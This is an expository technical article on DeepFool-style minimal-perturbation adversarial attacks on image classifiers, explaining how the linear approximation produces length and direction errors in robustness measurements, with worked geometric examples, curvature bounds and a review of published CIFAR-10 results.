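# Linear approximation errors in DeepFool-style minimal-perturbation attacks and how they are corrected

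## Minimal perturbations and DeepFool's linear step

DeepFool is an algorithm that estimates how little an input must change before a classifier changes its answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced it in *DeepFool* for neural networks that classify images. Shortly before, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that such networks can be very accurate on ordinary images and still mislabel the same images after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Szegedy's method of finding one was slow. The fast gradient sign method of Ian Goodfellow and colleagues was quicker but gave only a rough idea of how small the perturbation could be.

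DeepFool is fast because at each step it treats the classifier as a linear function, for which a short formula gives the exact smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. Trained networks are not linear, so the perturbation DeepFool returns can be larger than necessary, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score for each class. In a neural network these scores are the logits, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A final softmax function usually turns the logits into probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order but changes the gradients of the scores, which matters to any method that uses gradients. Separate symbols for logits and softmax outputs are therefore helpful, and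 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses them.

Suppose the network gives x the label a. For any rival class k, the margin function is the difference between the two logits:

f′ₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − fₐ(x)

It is negative when class k scores lower than class a, and zero when the two tie. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest-scoring classes tie.

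A norm measures the size of a perturbation r. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed. Norms are used as a proxy for visibility, which is very hard to define mathematically (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019, *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*). In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) acknowledge that the L2 norm may not describe a practical attack on images, but they study it because its geometry is easy to interpret and analyse. Lengths below are L2 lengths unless another norm is named.

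The minimal perturbation is the smallest r, under the chosen norm, that changes the label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

The length of the minimal perturbation is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Classes tie on the boundary, and Moosavi Dezfooli counts a point that lands exactly there as having changed its label.

This distance is a useful measure of robustness because it covers every size of attack. Evaluations often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each of them by up to some budget ε. Robust accuracy at any ε can be calculated by counting the inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on this. For example, if four correctly classified images have distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, robust accuracy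 is 50% at a budget of 0.35 and 25% at 0.5. A test at one budget would give only one of these figures, and the choice of budget can change which of two models ranks higher. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from the customary L2 budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 17 defended models shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

The distances must be accurate, but no formula gives the minimal distance for a deep network. Attack algorithms search for it, and the size of any successful perturbation they find is an upper bound on the true minimum. If an attack returned 0.36 for the second of the four images, whose true distance is 0.3, the measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.35 would be 75% instead of 50%.

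DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack and searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Fixed-budget attacks, such as projected gradient descent, search for any successful perturbation within a preset size ε. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) writes the fixed-budget problem as minimising a loss, a number that falls as the network's answer gets worse, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε. A run shows only whether the attack can succeed at that ε, and the objective does not favour using less than the whole budget. To find the smallest budget that worked, Cinà and colleagues ran the attack repeatedly, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until they had bracketed that budget, then narrowing the range by bisection. The minimum-norm problem is harder to solve directly because labels change abruptly, so requiring a different label gives no gradient to follow. DeepFool instead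 uses the margin functions, which do have gradients.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

With two classes, the sign of a single function f can give the label. If f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant, the decision boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, and w is perpendicular to it.

To reach the boundary from x₀, a perturbation r must cancel the present value of f, which means w·r = −f(x₀). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is never larger than ‖w‖‖r‖. So r must be at least |f(x₀)|/‖w‖ long, and it can be that short only if it is parallel to w. Putting r = tw into the condition gives t‖w‖² = −f(x₀), and therefore

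r = −f(x₀) w/‖w‖²

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x₀ = (3, 4), then f(x₀) = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and ‖w‖² = 25, so r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. The new point is (0.6, 0.8), where f is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Reaching the boundary by changing only the second coordinate would take a change of 5.

With several classes, each rival k has its own margin function. If the logits are linear, so are the margins, with weights w′ₖ = wₖ − wₐ. The region labelled a is the set of points where no margin is positive. Each rival cuts away one side of a hyperplane, and what remains is a convex polyhedron with x₀ inside it. The shortest way out leads through the nearest face. Since the distance to the hyperplane of rival k is |f′ₖ(x₀)|/‖w′ₖ‖, one computes this ratio for every rival, picks the class l for which it is smallest, and applies the two-class formula to that class:

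r = |f′ₗ(x₀)| w′ₗ/‖w′ₗ‖²

No other hyperplane can get in the way, because all the others are at least as far off.

The class with the second-highest logit is not necessarily the nearest one. If its logit trails the highest by 2 and its weight vector w′ₖ has length 1, it is at distance 2, while a class that trails by 3 with a weight vector of length 3 is at distance 1.

### The algorithm line by line

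In a deep network the margin functions curve, and the region with label a is no longer a polyhedron. DeepFool puts a polyhedron in its place at every step, the one that would be there if each margin function continued in a straight line from the current point. Replacing a function near a point by its value and gradient at that point is called linearisation:

f′ₖ(xᵢ + r) ≈ f′ₖ(xᵢ) + ∇f′ₖ(xᵢ)·r

The gradient ∇f′ₖ(xᵢ) now plays the part of the weights w′ₖ. The algorithm runs as follows.

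1. Record the label a of the original input x₀, and start there.
2. At the current point xᵢ, compute the margin f′ₖ and its gradient w′ₖ for every rival class k.
3. Choose the class l with the smallest |f′ₖ|/‖w′ₖ‖.
4. Take the step rᵢ = |f′ₗ| w′ₗ/‖w′ₗ‖², which leads to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.
5. If the network still gives xᵢ₊₁ the label a, go back to line 2. Otherwise stop and add up all the steps.
6. Multiply the sum by 1.02.

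The label a stays fixed, while the target class l may change from one round to the next. Line 2 takes the most computation because every class needs its own gradient. Implementations therefore tend to consider only the top-scoring classes. The attack library CleverHans limits the search to a set number of them, and *deepfool.py*, a third-party PyTorch implementation on GitHub, uses ten by default, including the original class.

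The factor in line 6 is needed because the formula computes a step to the boundary and not beyond it, so the points can approach the boundary without ever crossing it. For example, let f(x) = x² − 1 and start at x₀ = 3, where the nearest boundary point is 1 and the true distance is 2. The steps lead to 1.667, then 1.133, then 1.008, always on the original side. After three steps the perturbation is −1.992. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives −2.032, which puts the input at 0.968, across the boundary. The published listing tests the label before this multiplication, so with exact arithmetic the loop would never end on this function. The GitHub code tests the label after the multiplication and also stops after at most 50 steps.

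Line 4 computes the shortest step from the current point xᵢ to the linearised boundary, without using the original input x₀. This makes no difference in the one-variable example, because all the steps lie on one line. With thousands of pixels, the gradient can change direction between steps. The path then bends, and its endpoint can be further from x₀ than the nearest boundary point is.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that their two-class algorithm is a form of Newton's method, the standard procedure for finding where a function is zero, applied to fewer equations than unknowns. Newton's method can converge to a zero that is not the nearest. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later gave a convergence result for two classes that has the same limitation. They assume that the gradient changes at a rate of at most β, that its length stays above ζ, and that a boundary point lies within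 a distance ε of the start, with ε < (ζ/β)². Under these conditions the steps converge to a point on the boundary, but the result does not guarantee that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary there, as the minimal perturbation must be.

### What the 2015 experiments measured

In the original paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and write that it "is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation". They add that the perturbations they saw in practice were very small, and that they believed these were good approximations of the optimal one.

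As evidence, they compared DeepFool with the two earlier methods on six networks. Two classified handwritten digits from MNIST, two classified CIFAR-10 images, and two classified the much larger photographs of ImageNet. For every image, they divided the length of the perturbation by the length of the image, then averaged the results.

| Network | DeepFool | Szegedy's method | Fast gradient sign |
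|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | – | 0.035 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

DeepFool found smaller perturbations than Szegedy's method on all four networks where both ran, though the difference on Network in Network was slight. It was also much faster, taking 1.1 seconds per image on that network, while Szegedy's method took more than 50. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps.

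The gap to the fast gradient sign method is much wider, but the comparison is uneven. That method needs a preset perturbation size, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest one that fooled the classifier on 90% of the images, so an image close to the boundary received as large a change as a distant one. The true minimum was unknown, so the table shows that DeepFool came closer to it than the alternatives of the time, but not how close.

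In a second set of experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs on perturbed images. With DeepFool's images, robustness rose by about 50% on MNIST and about 40% for Network in Network. With fast-gradient images, robustness sometimes fell, and the test error of Network in Network rose from 11.5% to 21.2%. They suspected that the fast-gradient perturbations were too large, and found that doubling or tripling the length of DeepFool's perturbations also reduced the benefit. They measured robustness with DeepFool, so all these robustness figures include any error in its distances.

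They then fine-tuned a Network in Network on fast-gradient images and measured its robustness with both methods. The fast-gradient measurements exaggerated the improvement and missed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that an inaccurate attack can lead to wrong conclusions about a network. That concern now also applies to DeepFool. When Cinà and colleagues ranked attack implementations by how close they came to the smallest perturbations found by any of them, two versions of DeepFool were among the five worst for the L2 norm on CIFAR-10.

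## How the linear step misses the nearest boundary point

A perturbation found by DeepFool can be too long because it ends beyond the decision boundary, because it meets the boundary somewhere other than the nearest point, or both. Explanations of this often confuse two properties of a classifier that can occur independently, non-linearity of the margin function and curvature of the boundary. The margin function is non-linear along the step if the margin changes at a varying rate as the input moves. The boundary is curved if its normal turns as one moves along it.

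### Flat boundaries, curved boundaries and the score

Suppose a classifier has two classes and a linear logit margin, so the boundary is flat. If the original class leads by 5 and the margin's gradient has length 1, the boundary is exactly 5 away. DeepFool divides 5 by 1, takes a step of 5 and lands on the boundary.

DeepFool can overshoot the boundary when it is run on the probability instead. With two classes, softmax turns a lead of z into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, and the classes tie at the same boundary, where p − 0.5 = 0. At z = 5, p − 0.5 is 0.4933, but the sigmoid has almost levelled off and its slope, p(1 − p), is only 0.00665. Dividing 0.4933 by this slope gives a step of about 74, when a step of 5 would reach the boundary. The step is in exactly the right direction and changes the label, so the algorithm stops.

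Other rescalings make the step too short. If the score is the cube of the lead, its value is 125 and its slope is 75, so the first step is only 1.67, and each later step covers a third of the remaining distance.

*The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026) gives a general rule for how transforming a score f changes the DeepFool step. Replacing f by ψ(f), where ψ is an increasing function with ψ(0) = 0, leaves every decision and the direction of the step unchanged, but the step's length becomes |ψ(f)|/(ψ′(f)‖∇f‖). Only multiplication by a positive constant leaves the length unchanged at every score, so DeepFool distances computed from softmax outputs are not comparable with distances computed from logits. The paper studies recourse, which means telling a person rejected by an automated system what to change in order to be accepted, and uses a single DeepFool step as the advice.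 On three datasets of personal records, Yueksel could move the success rate of this step anywhere between 0 and 1 by changing ψ.

A curved boundary does not always cause an error. For example, the function f(x) = ‖x‖ − 2 has a circular boundary of radius 2 around the origin. At a point half a unit from the centre, f is −1.5 and its gradient has length 1 and points straight outwards, so DeepFool takes a step of 1.5 and reaches the nearest boundary point exactly.

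Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, separate the two properties by measuring curvature on the boundary. They use the shape operator, a linear map that describes how the normal turns as one moves along a surface. In an n-dimensional input space, it gives n − 1 principal curvatures. Rescaling the score does not change them because the boundary does not move. Paiton and colleagues also note that, at the boundary point closest to the input, the boundary can curve towards the input only if its radius of curvature exceeds the distance between that point and the input. If it curved more tightly, neighbouring boundary points would be closer to the input. The circle example meets this condition, with a radius of 2 and a distance of 1.5.

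### An ellipse worked in full

In most cases the score is non-linear and the boundary is curved as well. Take two input values, x and y, and the function

f(x, y) = x²/4 + y² − 1

whose boundary is an ellipse. Start inside it at (1, 0.5), where f = 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. The gradient is (x/2, 2y) = (0.5, 1), and its squared length is 1.25. DeepFool's step is therefore

(0.5/1.25)(0.5, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

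which leads to (1.2, 0.9) and has length 0.447. At this point f = 0.36 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.17. The sign has changed, so the algorithm stops after one step. (The final multiplication by 1.02 would lengthen the perturbation to 0.456. The rest of the example leaves it out.)

The perturbation crosses the boundary before reaching its endpoint. A line search finds the crossing by testing points (1 + 0.2t, 0.5 + 0.4t) with t between 0 and 1. Along this line f = −0.5 + 0.5t + 0.17t², which is zero at t = 0.789. Ending the perturbation there reduces its length to 0.353.

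The nearest boundary point lies in a slightly different direction. The displacement to it must be parallel to the gradient there, so (x − 1, y − 0.5) = μ(x/2, 2y) for some number μ. Solving this together with f = 0 gives μ ≈ 0.199 and the point (1.111, 0.832).

| Perturbation | End point | Length |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool's step | (1.200, 0.900) | 0.447 |
| The same direction after a line search | (1.158, 0.815) | 0.353 |
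| Minimal perturbation | (1.111, 0.832) | 0.350 |

The length error is the part of the excess that the line search removes, about 0.09. The direction error is the remaining 0.003. In general, if a perturbation r first changes the label at tr, its length error is (1 − t)‖r‖ and its direction error is t‖r‖ minus the true distance.

Length error accounts for nearly all the excess in this example. The perturbation's direction is 7 degrees from the boundary's normal where it crosses, a cosine similarity of 0.993, which adds less than 1% to its length. The proportions can be very different in trained networks.

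A minimal perturbation ends on the boundary and is perpendicular to it, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues base their analysis of DeepFool on these two properties. Length error violates the first property, and direction error usually violates the second. But a perturbation can have both properties and still not be minimal. In the circle example, the line to the point on the far side is also perpendicular to the boundary, but that point is 2.5 away, while the nearest point is 1.5 away.

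### Bounds from second derivatives

The size of these errors depends on how fast the gradient changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and its norm is the greatest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance. Let |f| = a at the starting point, let g be the length of the gradient there, and suppose that the norm of the Hessian is at most β in the surrounding region. Taylor's theorem then gives

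f(x + r) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·r + e, with |e| ≤ β‖r‖²/2

DeepFool chooses r so that the first two terms cancel, and the length of this r is a/g. Only the error term e is left, so after one step

|f(x + r)| ≤ β(a/g)²/2

In the ellipse example the second derivatives are 0.5 and 2, so β = 2. The bound is 2 × 0.2/2 = 0.2, and the actual value is 0.17.

The same expansion limits how close the boundary can be. To reach it, a perturbation of length R has to change f by a. The linear term can contribute at most gR and the error term at most βR²/2. Hence gR + βR²/2 ≥ a, and solving this quadratic inequality gives

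R ≥ (√(g² + 2βa) − g)/β

For the ellipse, this lower bound is (√3.25 − √1.25)/2 = 0.342. The line search found a successful perturbation of size 0.353, so the true distance is between 0.342 and 0.353, and the direction error is at most 0.011. This calculation doesn't require knowing where the nearest point is.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for any margin function with continuous second derivatives. Their bound is the maximum over R of min(R, a/(g + Rβ/2)), where β is the largest Hessian norm within distance R of the input. If β is constant, the two terms are equal at the R given by the formula above. For several classes, they compute the bound for each rival class's margin function and take the smallest.

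Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derive the same lower limit for a loss function, assuming that it is quadratic near the input. They add an upper limit by moving only in the direction in which the loss curves upwards most. In the ellipse example this is the y direction, and moving from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.866) reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.366, slightly farther than with the line search. The two limits coincide when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. In their CIFAR-10 network, the average cosine between these two directions was 0.43, and it rose to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. Two random directions would give about 0.02.

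These limits depend on how the score is scaled, although the true distance does not. In the sigmoid example, the second derivative of p is at most 0.0962, and the lower limit on the distance is 3.1. The lower limit computed from the logits is exactly 5.

#### Overshooting and stopping short

To find the sign of the value left after a step, which the bound does not give, one needs κ, the second derivative of f in the direction of the step. Yueksel writes the value left after a step of length d as κd²/2 plus a remainder of at most Md³/6, where M limits how fast the second derivative changes along the step. Here f starts negative and is zero on the boundary, so when the remainder is small, the step goes past the boundary if κ is positive and stops short if κ is negative. For the ellipse, κ = 1.7 and d² = 0.2, so κd²/2 gives the 0.17 found above.

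To test the rule, Yueksel trained 80 shallow models and compared the share of rejected inputs whose step crossed the boundary with the share for which κ was positive. The two shares correlated at 0.985. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the share that crossed was on average 8.2 percentage points lower than the share with positive κ, so the sign of κ is a good but imperfect guide to whether a step crosses the boundary.

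When a step stops short of the boundary, DeepFool takes another step from the new point, so the shortfall does not directly add length error. A step that overshoots changes the label and ends the run. Length error therefore comes from the last step, apart from the factor of 1.02.

No fixed scaling factor can correct the linear step's error for every function. Yueksel proves this with pairs of functions that have the same value and gradient at the input but curve in opposite directions. Suppose f = −1 and the slope is 1 at the input. If the second derivative along the step is 0.4, the boundary is 0.854 away, and if it is −0.4, the boundary is 1.382 away. DeepFool computes a step of 1 in both cases. Multiplying that step by 1.382 would reach the second function's boundary but overshoot the first's by 0.528. Distinguishing the two functions requires more information, such as the value of f at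 another point.

Yueksel also shows that the length of DeepFool's first step differs from the true distance by at most Ld²/(2γ). Here L is an upper bound on the Hessian norm, and γ is the smallest gradient norm in a ball around the input that contains both the end of the step and the nearest boundary point. The result also assumes that one can follow the gradient from the end of the step back to the boundary without leaving the ball. The bound is too loose to be useful for the ellipse, where the actual difference is 0.098. The ball must have a radius of at least 0.447, and the gradient norm falls to 0.447 at its edge, so the bound allows a difference of 0.447, the full length of the step.

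#### Networks made of linear pieces

Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and is linear within each. Croce and Hein (2019) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that a linearisation therefore describes the network exactly near the current point. It stops being exact at the edge of the region, where the gradient can jump.

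The second-order bounds do not account for jumps in the gradient. Suppose the margin starts at −5 and rises at a rate of 1 for one unit of distance, then at a rate of 10. The boundary is 1 + 4/10 = 1.4 away, but the Hessian is zero at the starting point, and putting β = 0 into the lower bound would wrongly give a distance of at least 5. The 2018 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deals with this by comparing gradients at two points a finite distance apart. This captures changes across several regions, but it only estimates β, because the gradient may change faster elsewhere.

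### How direction error builds up

Because DeepFool's steps don't take into account the original input x₀, a sideways movement in one step can remain in the final perturbation even if every later step moves straight toward the boundary.

The linear step can miss the nearest boundary point even when the boundary is flat. Let f(x, y) = (y − 1)eˣ and start at the origin. The boundary is the line y = 1, and its nearest point is (0, 1), at distance 1. But decreasing x also brings f closer to zero, because it shrinks the factor eˣ. The gradient at the origin is (−1, 1), so DeepFool moves diagonally to (−0.5, 0.5). The next two steps lead to (−0.7, 0.9) and (−0.710, 0.999). The third step is almost straight up, but it doesn't undo the 0.7 of sideways movement from the first two.

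The perturbation now has length 1.226. Multiplying it by 1.02 takes it across the boundary with a length of 1.25. A line search could remove only about 0.02 of this, leaving a direction error of about 0.23. This error arises because the gradient changes direction between the input and the boundary. Such a change often occurs when the boundary is curved or when, as in this example, the margin function is steeper in some places than in others.

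Croce and Hein say that DeepFool's main weakness is that nothing pulls it towards the original input x₀, and that it typically goes further than necessary. Their own attack also uses the projection of x₀ onto the current linearised boundary. SuperDeepFool corrects the direction with a different projection.

### Choosing the wrong class

With several classes, DeepFool picks the rival class with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient length. Croce and Hein note that this identifies the nearest class if the linear approximation is correct. When the approximation is wrong, DeepFool can move toward a class that is further away.

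For example, start at (0, 0) with two rivals, B and C, whose margin functions are

f′_B = x − 1
f′_C = 2y² + y − 2

Both gradients have length 1 at the start, so the ratios are 1 for B and 2 for C. DeepFool chooses B and reaches its boundary at a distance of 1. But the margin of C rises faster and faster as y increases and reaches zero at y = 0.781, so the perturbation towards B is 28% longer than necessary.

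All of this excess is direction error, and the usual checks would not detect it. The perturbation towards B ends exactly on the boundary and has an alignment of 1, so a line search along it cannot shorten it, and a projection based on the normal at its endpoint leaves it unchanged. To find the shorter perturbation, an attack has to try class C or start its search elsewhere.

DeepFool chooses the target class again at every step, which helps if an early choice was wrong. However, when the target changes, the steps already taken towards the first class stay in the total perturbation and can add to the direction error. Implementations that consider only the highest-scoring classes can also leave out the class with the nearest boundary.

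### Ignoring the permitted input range

Pixel values have a fixed range, often 0 to 1, but DeepFool's formula does not include it, so a step can produce values outside that range. Clipping, which sets these values back to the nearest permitted ones, moves the point again. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) observes that for sparse perturbations, which change only a few pixels, the clipped image may no longer lie on the approximating hyperplane.

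The linear step can miss the nearest permitted boundary point even if the classifier is perfectly linear, because pixel values cannot exceed 1. For example, if two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5 and the label changes when their sum reaches 1.8, the sum has to rise by 0.4. The formula adds 0.2 to each pixel, giving 1.1 and 0.7. Clipping reduces the first value to 1, so the sum is only 1.7 and the attack does not reach the boundary. The smallest permitted perturbation adds 0.1 to the first pixel and 0.3 to the second. Its length is 0.316, so the linear estimate of 0.283 is too small.

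The smallest permitted perturbation is also not perpendicular to the boundary. Its alignment is 0.894 because the first pixel has reached its limit. Low alignment is therefore a sign of direction error only if no pixel has reached its limit. Croce and Hein avoid the problem within each linear step by computing the nearest point that satisfies both the boundary equation and the pixel limits.

### What the convergence result guarantees

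The two-class convergence result of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues requires ε < (ζ/β)², where β is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes, ζ is a lower limit on the gradient's length, and ε is the radius of a ball around x₀ that contains a boundary point.

The units in this condition do not match. If scores are in logits and inputs in pixel units, ζ is in logits per pixel unit and β in logits per squared pixel unit. Their ratio ζ/β is a length, so the condition compares a length with a squared length, and whether it holds depends on the pixel scale. Suppose ζ/β = 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The condition then requires ε < 0.25. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, ζ/β becomes 127.5 and the bound on ε becomes 16,256, which corresponds to 63.75 on the original scale. For the same classifier and a boundary point 0.4 away on the original scale, the condition fails on the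 first scale and can hold on the second.

The proof starts from a sound inequality. Let sₙ be the length of step n. The value left after it is at most βsₙ²/2, and the next gradient has length at least ζ, so

sₙ₊₁ ≤ βsₙ²/(2ζ)

The proof then replaces this with sₙ₊₁ ≤ sₙεβ²/ζ², which does not follow, and finally relies on a third condition, βε/ζ² < 1. A ratio between two step lengths must be dimensionless, but neither εβ²/ζ² nor βε/ζ² is.

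The sound inequality gives a sufficient condition with the right units, ε < ζ/β, provided that the assumptions about the gradient hold everywhere the steps go. The steps shrink if the length of the first one, s₁, is less than 2ζ/β. Since a boundary point lies within ε, Taylor's theorem gives s₁ ≤ ε + βε²/(2ζ). If ε < ζ/β, then s₁ < 1.5ζ/β, and every later step is at most three-quarters as long as the one before.

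The printed proof assumes without justification that all the steps stay inside the ball of radius ε, but DeepFool's first step can already leave it. In the ellipse example, a ball of radius 0.36 contains a boundary point, but the first step has length 0.447. Adding up the lengths of the shrinking steps shows that the assumptions may have to hold as far as 3.5ζ/β from the starting point.

Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, give a result that covers both points. For a single equation with the L2 norm, their method without damping takes exactly DeepFool's two-class step. In the symbols used here, they require

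δ = β|f(x₀)|/(2ζ²) < 1

which is a pure number. They also require the assumptions to hold in a ball of radius (2ζ/β)(δ + δ² + δ⁴ + δ⁸ + …), which is large enough to contain every step. The value of f then falls extremely quickly, with a bound proportional to δ after no steps, δ² after one, δ⁴ after two and δ⁸ after three.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the ellipse example, any ball of the required size includes points where the gradient is too short, so the conditions fail, but the steps still converge. The conditions also exclude most ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) proves fast convergence for a class of functions without continuous gradients, but only from starting points near the set of solutions.

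None of these results shows that the limit is the nearest boundary point. Polyak and Tremba state that they cannot guarantee this, and they list an algorithm for finding the closest solution as future research. In the ellipse example, if the steps continue after the label changes, they move back from (1.2, 0.9) and converge to (1.170, 0.811). This point is on the boundary and 0.354 from the start, while the nearest boundary point is 0.350 away.

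## What measurements of trained networks show

In the ellipse example, nearly all of the excess was length error. To see how DeepFool errs in trained networks, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran two tests on its perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. The first detects length error by shrinking a perturbation and checking whether the label stays changed. The second measures alignment, which helps to detect direction error.

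### Shrinking the perturbations

The shrinking test used 1,000 images and a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip some layers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues multiplied each DeepFool perturbation by each of 100 factors γ between 0 and 1. At each γ they recorded the fooling rate, the share of images whose label the shortened perturbation still changed. A minimal perturbation fails if it is shortened at all, so an accurate attack's fooling rate should collapse as soon as γ drops below 1.

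DeepFool's fooling rate dropped sharply only near γ = 0.9. The fooling rate at γ is essentially the share of perturbations that cross the boundary before a fraction γ of their length, so for many of them about the last tenth of their length is excess. The final multiplication by 1.02 alone would put the drop at about 0.98. The rest of the excess is overshoot in the last step.

This test cannot detect direction error.

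### Alignment at the boundary and at the end point

For the same ResNet-18, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used a line search to find where each perturbation crosses the boundary, then computed the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at that point. The cosines were widely spread, whereas those of minimal perturbations would cluster near 1.

They also compared three CIFAR-10 networks, this time taking the gradient at the perturbation's end point. LeNet is a small, early convolutional network, and WRN-28-10 is a 28-layer residual network with ten times the usual width. If the boundary were flat, a perturbation ending on it with this alignment would be longer than the shortest one by the factor in the last column.

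| Network | Cosine at the end point | Angle | Excess factor for a flat boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 27° | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 82° | 7.1 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 78° | 4.8 |

DeepFool's perturbations are fairly well aligned with the normal to the decision boundary in LeNet, but nearly parallel to the boundary in the two larger networks. Even in the larger networks, the cosine between the perturbation and the normal is well above the 0.02 expected of a random direction.

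The end point lies beyond the boundary, where the gradient may point in a different direction than at the crossing. For example, let f(x, y) = (y − 1)e¹⁰ˣ, whose boundary is the line y = 1, and suppose an attack starting at the origin returns the perturbation (0, 1.1), which has exactly the right direction. At the crossing, (0, 1), the gradient is (0, 1) and its cosine with the perturbation is 1. At the end point, (0, 1.1), the gradient is (1, 1) and the cosine is only 0.71. In the ellipse example the difference is negligible, with a cosine of 0.993 at the crossing and 0.990 at the end point.

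The values 0.14 and 0.21 may therefore understate alignment at the boundary. The line-search test on ResNet-18 doesn't have this problem and also showed poor alignment, so overshoot cannot fully explain the poor alignment.

### Checking the alignment against the lengths

If a perturbation ends on a flat boundary, the true distance to the boundary is the perturbation's length times its alignment, because only the part along the normal brings the input closer. We can use this to check whether the alignment figures are consistent with the lengths.

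On WRN-28-10, DeepFool's perturbations had a median length of 0.26. If the boundary were flat, an alignment of 0.21 would put it 0.055 away. The smallest median that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found with any attack was 0.09, using their own SuperDeepFool. The measured improvement over DeepFool was therefore a factor of 2.9, smaller than the 4.8 in the table.

The check properly applies to perturbations that end on the boundary. In an appendix, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a DeepFool perturbation length of 0.19 on a normally trained WRN-28-10, and 0.16 after a line search. They do not explain the difference between 0.26 and 0.19. Using 0.16 makes the mismatch larger, because the predicted distance falls to 0.034. The alignment would have to be 0.56 to match a distance of 0.09.

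These appendix figures also allow a rough split of the excess into length error and direction error. The line search removes 0.03 and at least 0.07 remains, so direction error is more than twice as large as length error, the reverse of the ellipse example.

The mismatch may arise partly because the end-point gradient gives too low an alignment, and partly because a typical cosine multiplied by a median length does not necessarily equal the median distance. The true median distance could also be below 0.09, since every attack gives only an upper bound. But the five other attacks in the comparison reached medians between 0.10 and 0.13, so a true median of 0.034 or 0.055 seems unlikely.

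Curvature could explain the mismatch too. Suppose the boundary is the parabola y = 0.09 + 4x² and the input is at the origin. The nearest boundary point is (0, 0.09), at a distance of 0.09. If an attack reaches the boundary at (0.1, 0.13), its perturbation has length 0.164. The normal there is parallel to (−0.8, 1), so the alignment is 0.24. Length times alignment is 0.039, less than half the true distance. The length, alignment and true distance in this example are close to the WRN-28-10 figures of 0.16, 0.21 and 0.09.

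The parabola bends away from the input. If the region with the original label were convex, it would lie entirely on one side of the tangent plane at the crossing, and the true distance would be at most length times alignment. So if 0.09 is close to the true distance and the alignment at the crossing is about 0.21, the region around a typical image is not convex.

In either case, dividing 1 by the alignment does not give how much too long a perturbation is. Low alignment means that a shorter perturbation probably exists, but it does not determine the length of that shorter perturbation.

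This also affects studies that use DeepFool to measure distance to the decision boundary. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the average length of DeepFool's perturbations during training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. It jumped after the first epoch and then declined, and they concluded that the boundary moves closer to the images. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. If the amount by which DeepFool overestimates the distance changes during training, the size of these trends is uncertain. They also describe linearising the class probabilities, which saturate as a network becomes more confident. Saturation tends to lengthen DeepFool's steps, so this error would tend to hide a decline rather than create one.

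### Principal curvatures and their sign

One can measure how a boundary curves at a point by cutting it with a plane that contains the normal and one direction along the surface. The cut is a curve, and its curvature at the point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. The principal curvatures are the curvatures in a particular set of perpendicular directions, the first of which is the direction of greatest curvature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Their average is the mean curvature.

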